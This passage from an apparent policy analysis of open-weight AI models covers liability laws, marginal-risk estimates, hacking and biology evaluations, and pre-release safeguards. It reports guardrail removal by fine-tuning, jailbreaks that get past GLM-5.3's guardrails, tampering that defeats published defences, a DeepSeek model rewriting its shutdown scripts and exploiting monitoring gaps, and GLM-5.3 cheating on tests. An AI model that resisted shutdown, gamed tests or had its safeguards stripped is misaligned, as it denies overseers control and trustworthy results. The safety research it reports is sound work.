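California's legislature tried to address modified copies directly in its 2024 bill, SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care not to produce a "covered model or covered model derivative" that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm (quoted in Choi, 2024, *Shifting the focus of AI liability from the systems to the builders*). Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies that others had fine-tuned with a limited amount of computing power. Anyone who used more than that amount became responsible for a new model. The bill also required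 developers to be able to shut down their models, but only the copies they still controlled. It thus made allowance for developers' loss of control over other people's copies after publication, but would still have kept the developers liable.

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and covers open weights, though it has no special rule for them. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, so a company that publishes a covered model's weights must publish a report on the model by the time of release. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk,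 and must write, publish and follow a plan for managing that risk.

SB 53 requires a developer to hold back a dangerous model only if the developer's own plan does. It also defines catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so an attack in which a gang directs the model at each step falls outside that clause, however much damage it does. For weapons, the law ignores information that people could already find from sources other than AI models, so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's that gives the same instructions.

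New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after the legislature brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). The act requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California. In both states, these fines apply only to large developers and only the attorney general can sue to collect them, so the money doesn't compensate victims.

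AI Frontiers complained in 2025 that California, New York and other states were trying to make frontier developers liable for what other people do with their models. The laws that California and New York passed don't go that far. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives victims no right to sue under it, and lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. But both states leave existing rights alone, so a victim can still sue for negligence. A developer's published safety plan could help the victim's case, since lawyers could compare it with what the developer did.

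Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three laws may be temporary, because in September 2026 senators were negotiating a federal bill that would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That duty could give victims more than the state laws do if it let them sue.

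### The same attack with a published and a hosted model

Suppose a large American company publishes a model under the MIT licence. An unknown person fine-tunes it to remove its refusals and uploads the new version under a false name. A gang downloads it, breaks into a hospital through an outdated remote-login system and locks the records for ransom. The hospital cancels operations for two weeks and loses $30 million. An ambulance has to take a patient to a hospital farther away, and the patient dies.

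Once the developer published the weights, it could no longer prevent the gang's attack on the hospital. The hosting site could have deleted the modified version of the model if someone had reported it in time, but it could not have deleted the gang's copy. By the night of the attack, only the gang and the hospital could have changed the outcome. The hospital could have updated its login system and kept backups offline.

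The gang is plainly liable, and whoever modified the model may be, but the police can't find either of them. The patient's family and the hospital can sue the developer for negligence, and the MIT licence doesn't stop them. The family has the better claim, because American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses, which make up much of the hospital's $30 million. Both have to show that the developer skipped a reasonable precaution and that taking it would have prevented the harm. The best evidence is on the gang's computers, but even if the police seized those, the developer could argue that the gang would have used another open-weight model.

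The state laws don't help much. One death and $30 million are far below their thresholds for a catastrophe, and the gang was directing the attack. In Europe, the family could claim under the new directive, but the hospital could not, because the directive compensates only human beings. The family would still have to show that the developer supplied the model commercially and that the model was defective. They might do better to sue the hospital over its outdated login system.

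Unless one of these claims succeeds, the hospital, its insurer, its patients and the family are left to bear the harm. The person who removed the guardrails loses nothing, though the developer may lose some reputation.

Suppose instead that the developer had kept the model on its own servers, and the gang had opened an account with a stolen credit card and tricked the model into helping. The developer would have had several more chances to stop the attack through its filters and staff, though it might have missed them all.

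The developer would also have had more decisions to defend in court. The victims' lawyers could demand its logs, which would show what the gang asked for and whether anybody ignored a warning. They could more easily prove that the gang used this model, and would have no trouble proving that the developer supplied it commercially. But the logs might show that the developer took every reasonable precaution and the gang got past them, in which case a negligence claim would fail and the victims would still bear the loss.

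Publishing a model's weights takes away nearly all of the developer's power to prevent misuse. In principle the developer is still liable for the decision to publish, just as someone who sells a van can be liable for its worn brakes. It can't easily plead that it had lost control of the model, because it gave up that control on purpose and knew what might follow. In practice its liability probably falls, because victims lose the logs they could have used as evidence, it becomes doubtful whether product liability applies, and the developer makes no later decisions for a court to criticise. How far it falls will depend on the first court to hear such a case, and on whether the judge thinks the model is more like an ordinary product, such as a car, or an inherently dangerous substance, such as anthrax.

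## How much risk a public release adds

A developer sued over the hospital attack would argue that the gang could have used another model. Regulators deciding whether to allow a release have to consider the same argument, because holding back a model protects nobody if criminals can already get an equally useful one. The argument is about *marginal risk*, the harm that the release itself adds. Researchers have tried to measure it mainly by testing what models can do, and they have better evidence on hacking than on biology.

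### A worked example

Suppose criminals in one country would lock the records of 70 hospitals a year using only old hacking tools and public information, and the AI models already available raise that to 100. A developer then publishes the weights of a better model, and the number rises to 108, so the release adds eight attacks. Criminals use the new model in 60 of the 108 attacks, but 52 of those would have happened without it, because many criminals switched to it from other tools.

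As a formula:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Nobody can observe what happens both with and without the release, so at least one of the two attack counts is always an estimate. The added risk also depends on which alternative the release is compared with. Suppose the developer had instead kept the model on its own servers, a few criminals had bypassed its safeguards, and there had been 103 attacks.

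| Baseline | Attacks at the baseline | Attacks the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI models at all | 70 | 38 |
| Models already available | 100 | 8 |
| The same model, hosted with guardrails | 103 | 5 |

The figure of 38 is the relevant one for judging whether AI in general has made hospitals less safe. For a developer, the relevant figure is eight when choosing between publishing a model and shelving it, and five when choosing between publishing and hosting it. People who argue about open weights often use different baselines without noticing, and then accuse each other of exaggerating.

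The added risk also depends on how soon a rival would have published an equally good model. If that were three months later, the release would add only two attacks, a quarter of the eight it would add over a full year. But each release also raises the baseline for the next. The next developer starts from 108 attacks a year, and five releases that each add eight leave the country with 40 more, even though each developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

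### Where the method comes from

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this way of thinking into a framework for judging open-weight models. It has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. Applied to the hospitals, they would go roughly like this:

1. Specify the threat. "Hacking" is too vague, whereas "criminal gangs locking hospital records for ransom" is something researchers can study.
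2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models, which is 70 attacks if closed models add none.
3. Look at existing defences, such as backups and security updates.
4. Present evidence of what publishing the weights would add.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition. Eight more attacks of a familiar kind are easier to handle than eight of a new kind.
6. State the assumptions and how uncertain they are.

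Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to review earlier work on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They found that researchers had covered different steps and made different assumptions, which explained some of their disagreements. They also concluded that the research was too limited to show how much risk open models added beyond that of older technology. The added risk could therefore be low, or it could be high but not yet measured.

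A policy brief by some of the same researchers suggested comparing open models with either closed models or older technologies such as search engines. In early 2024 the search engine was a natural choice, because models mostly repeated what people could look up. By late 2026 a criminal's alternative to a new open model was usually another open model. Kimi K3 could therefore look like a moderate step to a supporter of open release who compared it with the older GLM-5.2, and an enormous one to an opponent who compared it with a search engine.

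### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning, in which the researchers retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a biological threat, let the model practise them with a web browser, and rewarded it when it did well. For hacking, the model practised on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

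The retrained gpt-oss model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which the company's safety policy calls for extra protection. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have raised biological ability slightly but did not substantially advance it. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This design was sensible because attackers can retrain a model too. But being weaker than o3 is reassuring only if o3 is safe, and Greenblatt was not sure that it was. OpenAI could also monitor people who used o3 and close their accounts, so a slightly weaker model without those controls might add more risk than o3 did.

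OpenAI was also judging its own product, and it could try only the training methods it knew in 2025. Anyone who still has the model's weights can now try better methods.

### Government and independent tests of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 while Moonshot still controlled the weights. They published their results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Much of *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concerns exploits, programs that use a flaw in software to attack it. The institutes tested the model on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the flaw to being able to run any code on the target.

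Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight hacking model. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, whereas the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes also had it attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break through. It got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten.

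The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody gave it a way in. The same attack would be harder on a real network than on the simulated one, which nobody was defending. The simulation's builders had deliberately included a route through the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* supports the same conclusion. The security firm, which had also tested Meta's Muse Spark, found Kimi K3 much more reliable than earlier open models at keeping track of a long attack and recovering from failed attempts. On Irregular's harder FrontierCyber set, the model made progress but produced no verified solutions.

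So Kimi K3 probably let criminals download a more capable model than they could before, though one well short of the best closed models. The scores may understate how much this helps criminals in practice, because AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' server-side guardrails to measure their full ability. A criminal can't do that, and Kimi K3's own guardrails didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

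### GLM-5.3 and the argument about its dangers

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and had published the full weights by early September. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests the separate skill of building an attack that uses a flaw.

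On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared the model with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to approved defenders because it could build complete exploits without human help. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

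Fasano and colleagues also tried simple techniques for getting past GLM-5.3's guardrails, and these worked between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their guardrails on. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had also added systems that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work. A downloaded copy of the model includes the training but not those systems.

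Anthropic sells a competing product, and Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) notes the large commercial interests on both sides of the dispute. But other testers broadly support Anthropic's account of GLM-5.3's ability. CAISI had already called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In Irregular's tests, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), though it trailed the leading closed models.

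Even these scores should be read with care. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model broke its instructions in other Irregular tests and got some answers by cheating. This makes a correct answer weaker evidence of skill, though a model that ignores its instructions is also a concern.

Anthropic's choice of Mythos Preview as the comparison matters more. The comparison shows that a downloadable model had nearly reached an ability Anthropic once thought too dangerous to sell freely. But criminals never had Mythos Preview, so the comparison doesn't directly measure what GLM-5.3 added to their options. Kimi K3 is the better baseline for that. Six weeks earlier, it could not take full control of a single target in ExploitBench, so the step looks large on that comparison too.

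The main disagreement is over whether this extra ability has led to extra harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, that there was little public evidence of such harm. He thought that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, hacking would have increased but the world would have been "more or less fine". On this view, the predictions of catastrophe were testable and would soon be proved wrong.

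If no attack is publicly traced to a model in the month after its release, that is some evidence against an immediate disaster, but only weak evidence against a steady increase in harm. Suppose the release causes four serious attacks a year, at random times, and investigators publicly trace half of them to the model. The chance that they trace none in the first five weeks is then about 83%. Investigators may well trace fewer than half, since the developer has no logs of how private copies are used.

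Later in October, there was a rush of critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming platform GitLab. Some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the claim. He still thought many warnings had been exaggerated, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement that Mythos in criminal hands "would be an actual disaster". But he was nervous about his own position. He now expected an expensive change in how the whole industry maintains software, and was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for that.

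Lambert describes an experiment by Epoch AI that helps explain why a model's capabilities don't lead directly to harm. Epoch's staff used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to put the page online and get people to visit it, which is a real obstacle, though fraudsters persuade people to click on links every day.

Black October doesn't settle the matter either, because a list of newly disclosed flaws doesn't identify victims, and closed models find flaws too. The evidence supports Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 made strong hacking ability much easier to get, but nobody has yet shown how many additional attacks followed.

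### A DeepSeek model with and without guardrails

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares DeepSeek's model with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol in hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. The model was less capable than the best open-weight model in all five areas. It could help people find and exploit security flaws, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, for the work, but it agreed the fee in advance and had no power to change the findings.

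By November, this model added little to what a criminal could already download. Concordia AI nevertheless warns that low ability doesn't guarantee low risk, because guardrails made a large difference. When its testers adapted their tricks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Extra guardrails of the kind a provider can run restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest improvement in biology.

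The model rewrote its shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without the extra guardrails, and in 12% with them. A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported a similar finding from a Chinese safety group, along with signs that DeepSeek's latest model could exploit gaps in monitoring.

The drop from 40% without guardrails to 12% with them suggests that the provider's guardrails prevented most of the resistance to shutdown, and people who run the model privately would have to set up similar protection themselves. These percentages don't predict how often a downloaded copy would resist its owner. Concordia AI noticed that the model often seemed to recognise the shutdown tests as tests, so it might behave better or worse elsewhere. Resisting shutdown in 40% of staged cases is also far short of being able to escape and survive,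 and Concordia AI found that the model had only limited ability to copy or improve itself.

Concordia AI also tested the model only through an online service. It didn't retrain the weights the way OpenAI had with gpt-oss, so "without guardrails" here means the model as DeepSeek trained it. An attacker who fine-tuned a copy might do more harm with it.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Computer tests resemble real hacking fairly closely because both happen on computers, but biological work also takes manual skill. Even if a model explains how to grow cells, somebody still has to keep them alive and uncontaminated. Hong and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether language models helped 153 novices carry out laboratory tasks relevant to both medicine and weapons. Their randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, took place in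 a real laboratory and is the largest published trial of its kind.

The researchers registered their plan before the trial and fixed their statistical analysis before learning who had received AI help. Independent judges decided who had succeeded. Access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether novices completed the core set of tasks. This is the best evidence so far that a model's high scores on biology questions can exaggerate what a beginner can do in the lab with the model's help. It should lower estimates of how much risk those models added.

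A trial with about 76 people in each group can't show that AI help added nothing. Suppose one in ten novices could finish the work unaided and two in ten could with AI help. A trial of that size would miss the difference more often than not, by the usual statistical standard. Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year requires the yearly chance of a pandemic to rise by only a fraction of a percentage point, which no laboratory trial could detect.

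The trial also studied beginners. A biology graduate who is stuck on one step may get more help from a model than a beginner would, because the graduate can tell a useful suggestion from a bad one. According to Concordia AI, DeepSeek's model, which is far from the best, may already make laboratory troubleshooting easier.

The most important limitation is that the trial tested models from mid-2025. Newer models had replaced them by the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The trial therefore can't show whether a late-2026 model would help. Repeating it would take months, and by then the new results would also describe old models, so regulators who wait for laboratory evidence about the latest model will always be at least one generation behind.

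### Whether wide access helps hackers or defenders more

Attackers and defenders can use the same model to find the same flaw, but defenders then have more to do. Someone must write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything, and get everybody to install it. If the owners of 95% of 200,000 vulnerable servers install it within two weeks, an attacker still has 10,000 targets. The fix may also show the attacker where the flaw was.

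The figures for 2026 suggest that people are finding security flaws faster than they are fixing them. Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that attackers were exploiting about 1.4% of recorded flaws, much the same share as before. Because the total has more than doubled, the number of exploited flaws has risen from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400.

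Some defenders are keeping up, but others aren't. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026 (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). VulnCheck reviewed a public list of flaws that Anthropic's models had found, and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).

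These numbers cast doubt on how much a head start helps by itself. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders who got Mythos Preview in April, through a scheme called Project Glasswing, found more than 10,000 flaws. They had about five months before anyone could download a model of similar strength, but they couldn't use all of that time because repairs depended on people who were already overworked.

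Defenders benefit from open models too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. Z.ai said GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). It rated 1,097 of them as medium or high severity, and some were about 40 years old. But Z.ai found these flaws before it published the weights, so a company can do the same work with a closed model.

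Publication mainly helps defenders who haven't been approved and people whose legitimate work a closed model refuses. Hugging Face's staff were in that position when they turned to GLM-5.2 after the break-in at their company. A small firm with no security team gains less, because a free model doesn't install updates or restore backups unless someone sets it up to do so.

In the first months after a release, wide access to a strong hacking model probably helps attackers more than defenders. Over several years, defenders could come to benefit more, because old programs contain a limited number of flaws and companies can check new code before they ship it. Lambert expects the rise in discovered flaws to level off, but only after a long time. Delaying a release is most useful if someone uses the time to fix flaws, which is an argument for paying people to do that work.

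### Why a pandemic is harder to repair

Software companies can sometimes fix a flaw within days and send the fix to millions of machines overnight. People can't be protected from a new virus that quickly, and Amodei expects defence against a pandemic to take years even in the best case. During the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists designed vaccines within weeks of seeing the virus's genetic code, but trials took most of 2020, and many people in poorer countries were still waiting for a dose in 2022.

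AI might speed up the design of a vaccine, but design is already the quick part. Manufacturers would still need factories, doctors would need time to see whether the vaccine was safe, and some people would refuse it. Meanwhile, the virus would spread without further help from the attacker, whereas a ransomware gang has to break into each hospital whose systems it wants to lock.

A biological attack also requires physical work, which is probably why the novice trial found so little effect. Such an attack is much less likely to succeed than a computer attack, but if one started a pandemic, defenders would have far less chance of limiting the damage. A much smaller increase in the probability of a pandemic could therefore do more harm than a large increase in hacking.

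The benefits of publication also look smaller here. Most people who could use advanced virology to develop a vaccine work for universities, companies or public laboratories, which can apply for vetted access. Vaccine development has no large group of amateurs comparable to the thousands of volunteers who maintain software. A developer may also be able to remove much of the dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing it, if removal methods work well enough.

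On present evidence, wide access to a model that significantly helped people make pandemic viruses would favour attackers, probably for much longer than wide access to a model that helped with hacking. It is still unknown whether any open-weight model available in December 2026 helps that much.

### Who pays for the defence

Counting attacks leaves out what hospitals spend to prevent them. In the earlier example of a country with 100 hospital attacks a year, suppose each of the 5,000 hospitals responds to the new model by spending another $100,000 a year on security. If this fully offsets the model's effect, attacks stay at 100 a year, so the marginal risk measured in attacks is zero. But the hospitals together pay an extra $500 million a year, and the developer pays none of it unless it chooses to help.

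This matters for the argument that GLM-5.3's release turned out fine. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency cybersecurity workers were under strain in October, and sees the strain as a sign that the system is working. That may be right, but someone still has to pay for the workers' overtime. Rushed repairs can also cause damage. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the US director of national intelligence blamed an outage at the National Security Agency on efforts to fix flaws discovered by AI.

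Companies with weak defences may also pay more to borrow. The credit-rating firm Moody's expects this to happen as AI speeds up attacks, according to TechTarget's *AI will drive up credit cost of weak cyberdefenses, says Moody's* (2026). That gives companies a reason to improve their security, but a struggling firm could pay more interest because it couldn't afford better protection.

Large companies can hire specialists and spread the cost over many customers. Akshay Joshi of the World Economic Forum says small companies are falling further behind large ones in their ability to withstand attacks (interview by Zorz, 2026, *Geopolitics and the cyber resilience gap belong in your threat model*). Volunteers who maintain free software have even less to spend, although businesses everywhere depend on their work.

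Governments could take over some of the cost. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, testimony to two House subcommittees, Leiserson (2026) asked Congress to strengthen the country's institutions against AI-enabled attacks. Taxpayers would then pay for software repairs, much as they paid for Covid-19 vaccines. That is probably fairer than leaving each clinic to manage alone, though American taxpayers would pay partly because of models that Chinese companies published.

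## What developers can do to make weights safer before release

If developers could make a model safe before releasing it, hospitals and taxpayers would have less to pay for. The time before release is also a developer's main chance to meet its own responsibility. People who download a model can remove its trained-in refusals, so researchers have looked for changes that go deeper or are harder to undo.

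### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The simplest idea is to remove dangerous text from the training data so that the model never learns what it shouldn't pass on. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained some models on all the data, and for others they first removed text on dual-use biology, which can help with both medicine and weapons.

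Nobody can check hundreds of millions of documents by hand, so they filtered in two steps:

1. A program searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents had too few of these terms to raise concern and went straight into the training data.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the rest and scored how likely each was to contain unwanted material. The program discarded those above a set score.

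The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the second step and removed every document the word list had caught, about 8% of the total.

The researchers then asked the models questions about harmless topics closely related to biological weapons. They dropped many questions that a model could guess, since picking the longest answer was right 46% of the time. In the harder of two formats, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent overall loss in other subjects.

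The filtered models also resisted retraining on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps (small updates to the weights) and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after training. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for one such attack still costs only about $50. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, so if the cost rose in line with size, the same attack on it would cost around $20,000.

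Finding suitable text may be the bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection that its makers had deliberately kept fairly harmless. The collection and its tests had cost over $200,000 to produce. Someone assembling a dangerous collection would need expert help. Filtering could therefore stop a careless amateur, but probably not a well-funded group that already includes a biologist.

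A filtered model can also use information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a passage containing the answer, the filtered ones did well. The researchers point out that a person who can find the passage with a search tool may not need the model. This is reassuring about a single fact, but less so about a procedure scattered across forty papers, which a capable model could collect and explain. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. Filtered models might search poorly because they lack that expertise, but the researchers knew of no direct test in large models.

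More precise filters discard less of the useful text in training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with one-thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss on biology. Filtering also worked better as models grew, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger than the ones tested.

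Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend with size in protein language models, which train on protein sequences instead of text. Biologists usually publish such models with open weights, and the developers of two well-known ones, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left out viral data as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. The larger models became worse at tasks involving viruses and stayed about as good at the rest, though most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses. Retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80. Getting the data is a much smaller obstacle here, because scientists share protein sequences in public databases.

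Filtering at full scale is also harder than these experiments suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it promising for open weights but warns of high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality. Casper and colleagues add that one attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data was ineffective. Developers may discover a mistake only at the end of a long training run, when correcting it could mean starting again.

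### Removing knowledge after training

A developer with a finished model would rather edit it than train another. *Unlearning* methods adjust the weights to suppress a chosen subject. In one of them, circuit breaking, the developer trains the model to scramble its internal calculations on harmful text while keeping them the same on harmless text.

O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breaking with filtering. Before any tampering, the two worked about equally well and had similarly small effects on general ability. Circuit breaking was better at stopping models from using a dangerous passage included in the prompt. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons, so a company adapting such a model for customer service could undo the protection without noticing. Combining the two methods gave the best results, though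 no combination stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the relevant passages.

Other unlearning methods have done no better. Casper and colleagues report that inventors often claim their new methods withstand thousands of retraining steps or more, but the best result in independent tests is several hundred. This is probably because unlearning mostly hides knowledge and leaves it in the weights, where a little retraining can recover it.

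### Making weights resist harmful retraining

Developers can also leave the knowledge in place and try to make the refusals permanent. During training, they retrain a copy of the model to be harmful, as an attacker would, and record how its weights change. They then train the original to keep refusing even when its weights shift in the same direction.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, which trains a model to resist simulated attacks and saves computing power by using each attack for many rounds of defence. In the main experiment, the researchers retrained a protected model with 1.5 billion parameters on three harmful datasets and tested it on three sets of dangerous requests. In the first combination, it complied with 18% of requests, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary safety training. In another, the figures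 were 71% and 76%, so the defence hardly helped. Even the lowest rate in any combination, 16%, is poor protection against somebody who can rephrase a question as often as they like.

Earlier defences did worse in independent tests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, some with special defences. It counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then built their own versions of seven published defences, and none withstood the full set of attacks.

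One defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12 on one model, but it also cut that model's accuracy on the general test from about 45% to about 18%, so few people would choose to download the model. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but in early tests, two larger ones with 32 and 70 billion were just as easy to alter.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering gives a developer one model without the dangerous knowledge. If the developer also wants a full version for vaccine researchers, it has to train a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from AE Studio and Anthropic, describes GRAM, a method intended to produce both from a single training run.

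A developer can train a model so that most of what it knows about a sensitive subject can be removed before release. Before training starts, the developer adds a small module to each layer of the model for every such subject. When the training text is about viruses, for example, the general weights and the virology modules work together to predict each word. The training program corrects their mistakes by updating the virology modules every time but the general weights only about half the time, so knowledge of viruses collects mostly in the modules. On general text, the program sometimes switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology modules and keep the rest of the model.

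Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of computer code. Each of these four subjects had its own modules, which could be deleted after training. Deleting a subject's modules worked nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and general ability stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Retraining recovered much less of the deleted subjects than it did of subjects removed with an unlearning method. Deleting modules also produced five versions of the model from one training run, while filtering needed five runs.

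GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were poor. When half the training text had no label, the filtered model ended up as good at the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, while the GRAM model was only as good as one 60% of the way through. This could be a real advantage, since no developer can label trillions of tokens correctly.

The retraining attack in these tests used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the lost ability. They tested models of up to 5 billion parameters and don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of their own size on the deleted subjects, but Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models were still better at those subjects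 than smaller ones. This matters because the risk of misuse depends on what the released model can do.

In Anthropic's July statement on open weights, Amodei cited the GRAM research as a possible way to make them safer. But Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. A developer that did use it could publish the model without the virology modules and offer the full version to approved laboratories from its own servers. It would then have to guard those modules well, because a thief could add them back to the published model.

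### Why biology may be easier than hacking

Dangerous biology depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why filtering worked for them but gave mixed results for researchers trying to make models less toxic, since a model can be rude without knowing any special facts. Rathi and Radford's models lost medical knowledge but kept biology, which suggests that even neighbouring subjects can be separated. Losing medical knowledge would be a serious drawback in a real product, but far fewer people need help with advanced virology.

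Attackers and defenders in cybersecurity need much the same skills. A programmer who wants to repair a flaw has to find it first, and may have to build a working attack to prove that it matters. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem for filtering. Roland and colleagues gave cybersecurity its own modules, but they measured how well the model predicted the text of research papers on the subject, which reveals little about whether it could break into a network.

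Models also learn hacking by practicing it, as GLM-5.3 did, and filtering the text they train on would not prevent that. A developer could leave out this practice, or at least the part that involves building attacks, since GLM-5.3's uneven scores suggest that finding flaws and exploiting them are partly separate skills. Moonshot took a partial step by filtering Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. But a model that programs very well already has most of the skills needed for hacking, and anyone who downloads it can add the missing practice. As long as customers want models that program very well, these methods will probably protect people less from hacking than from biological weapons.

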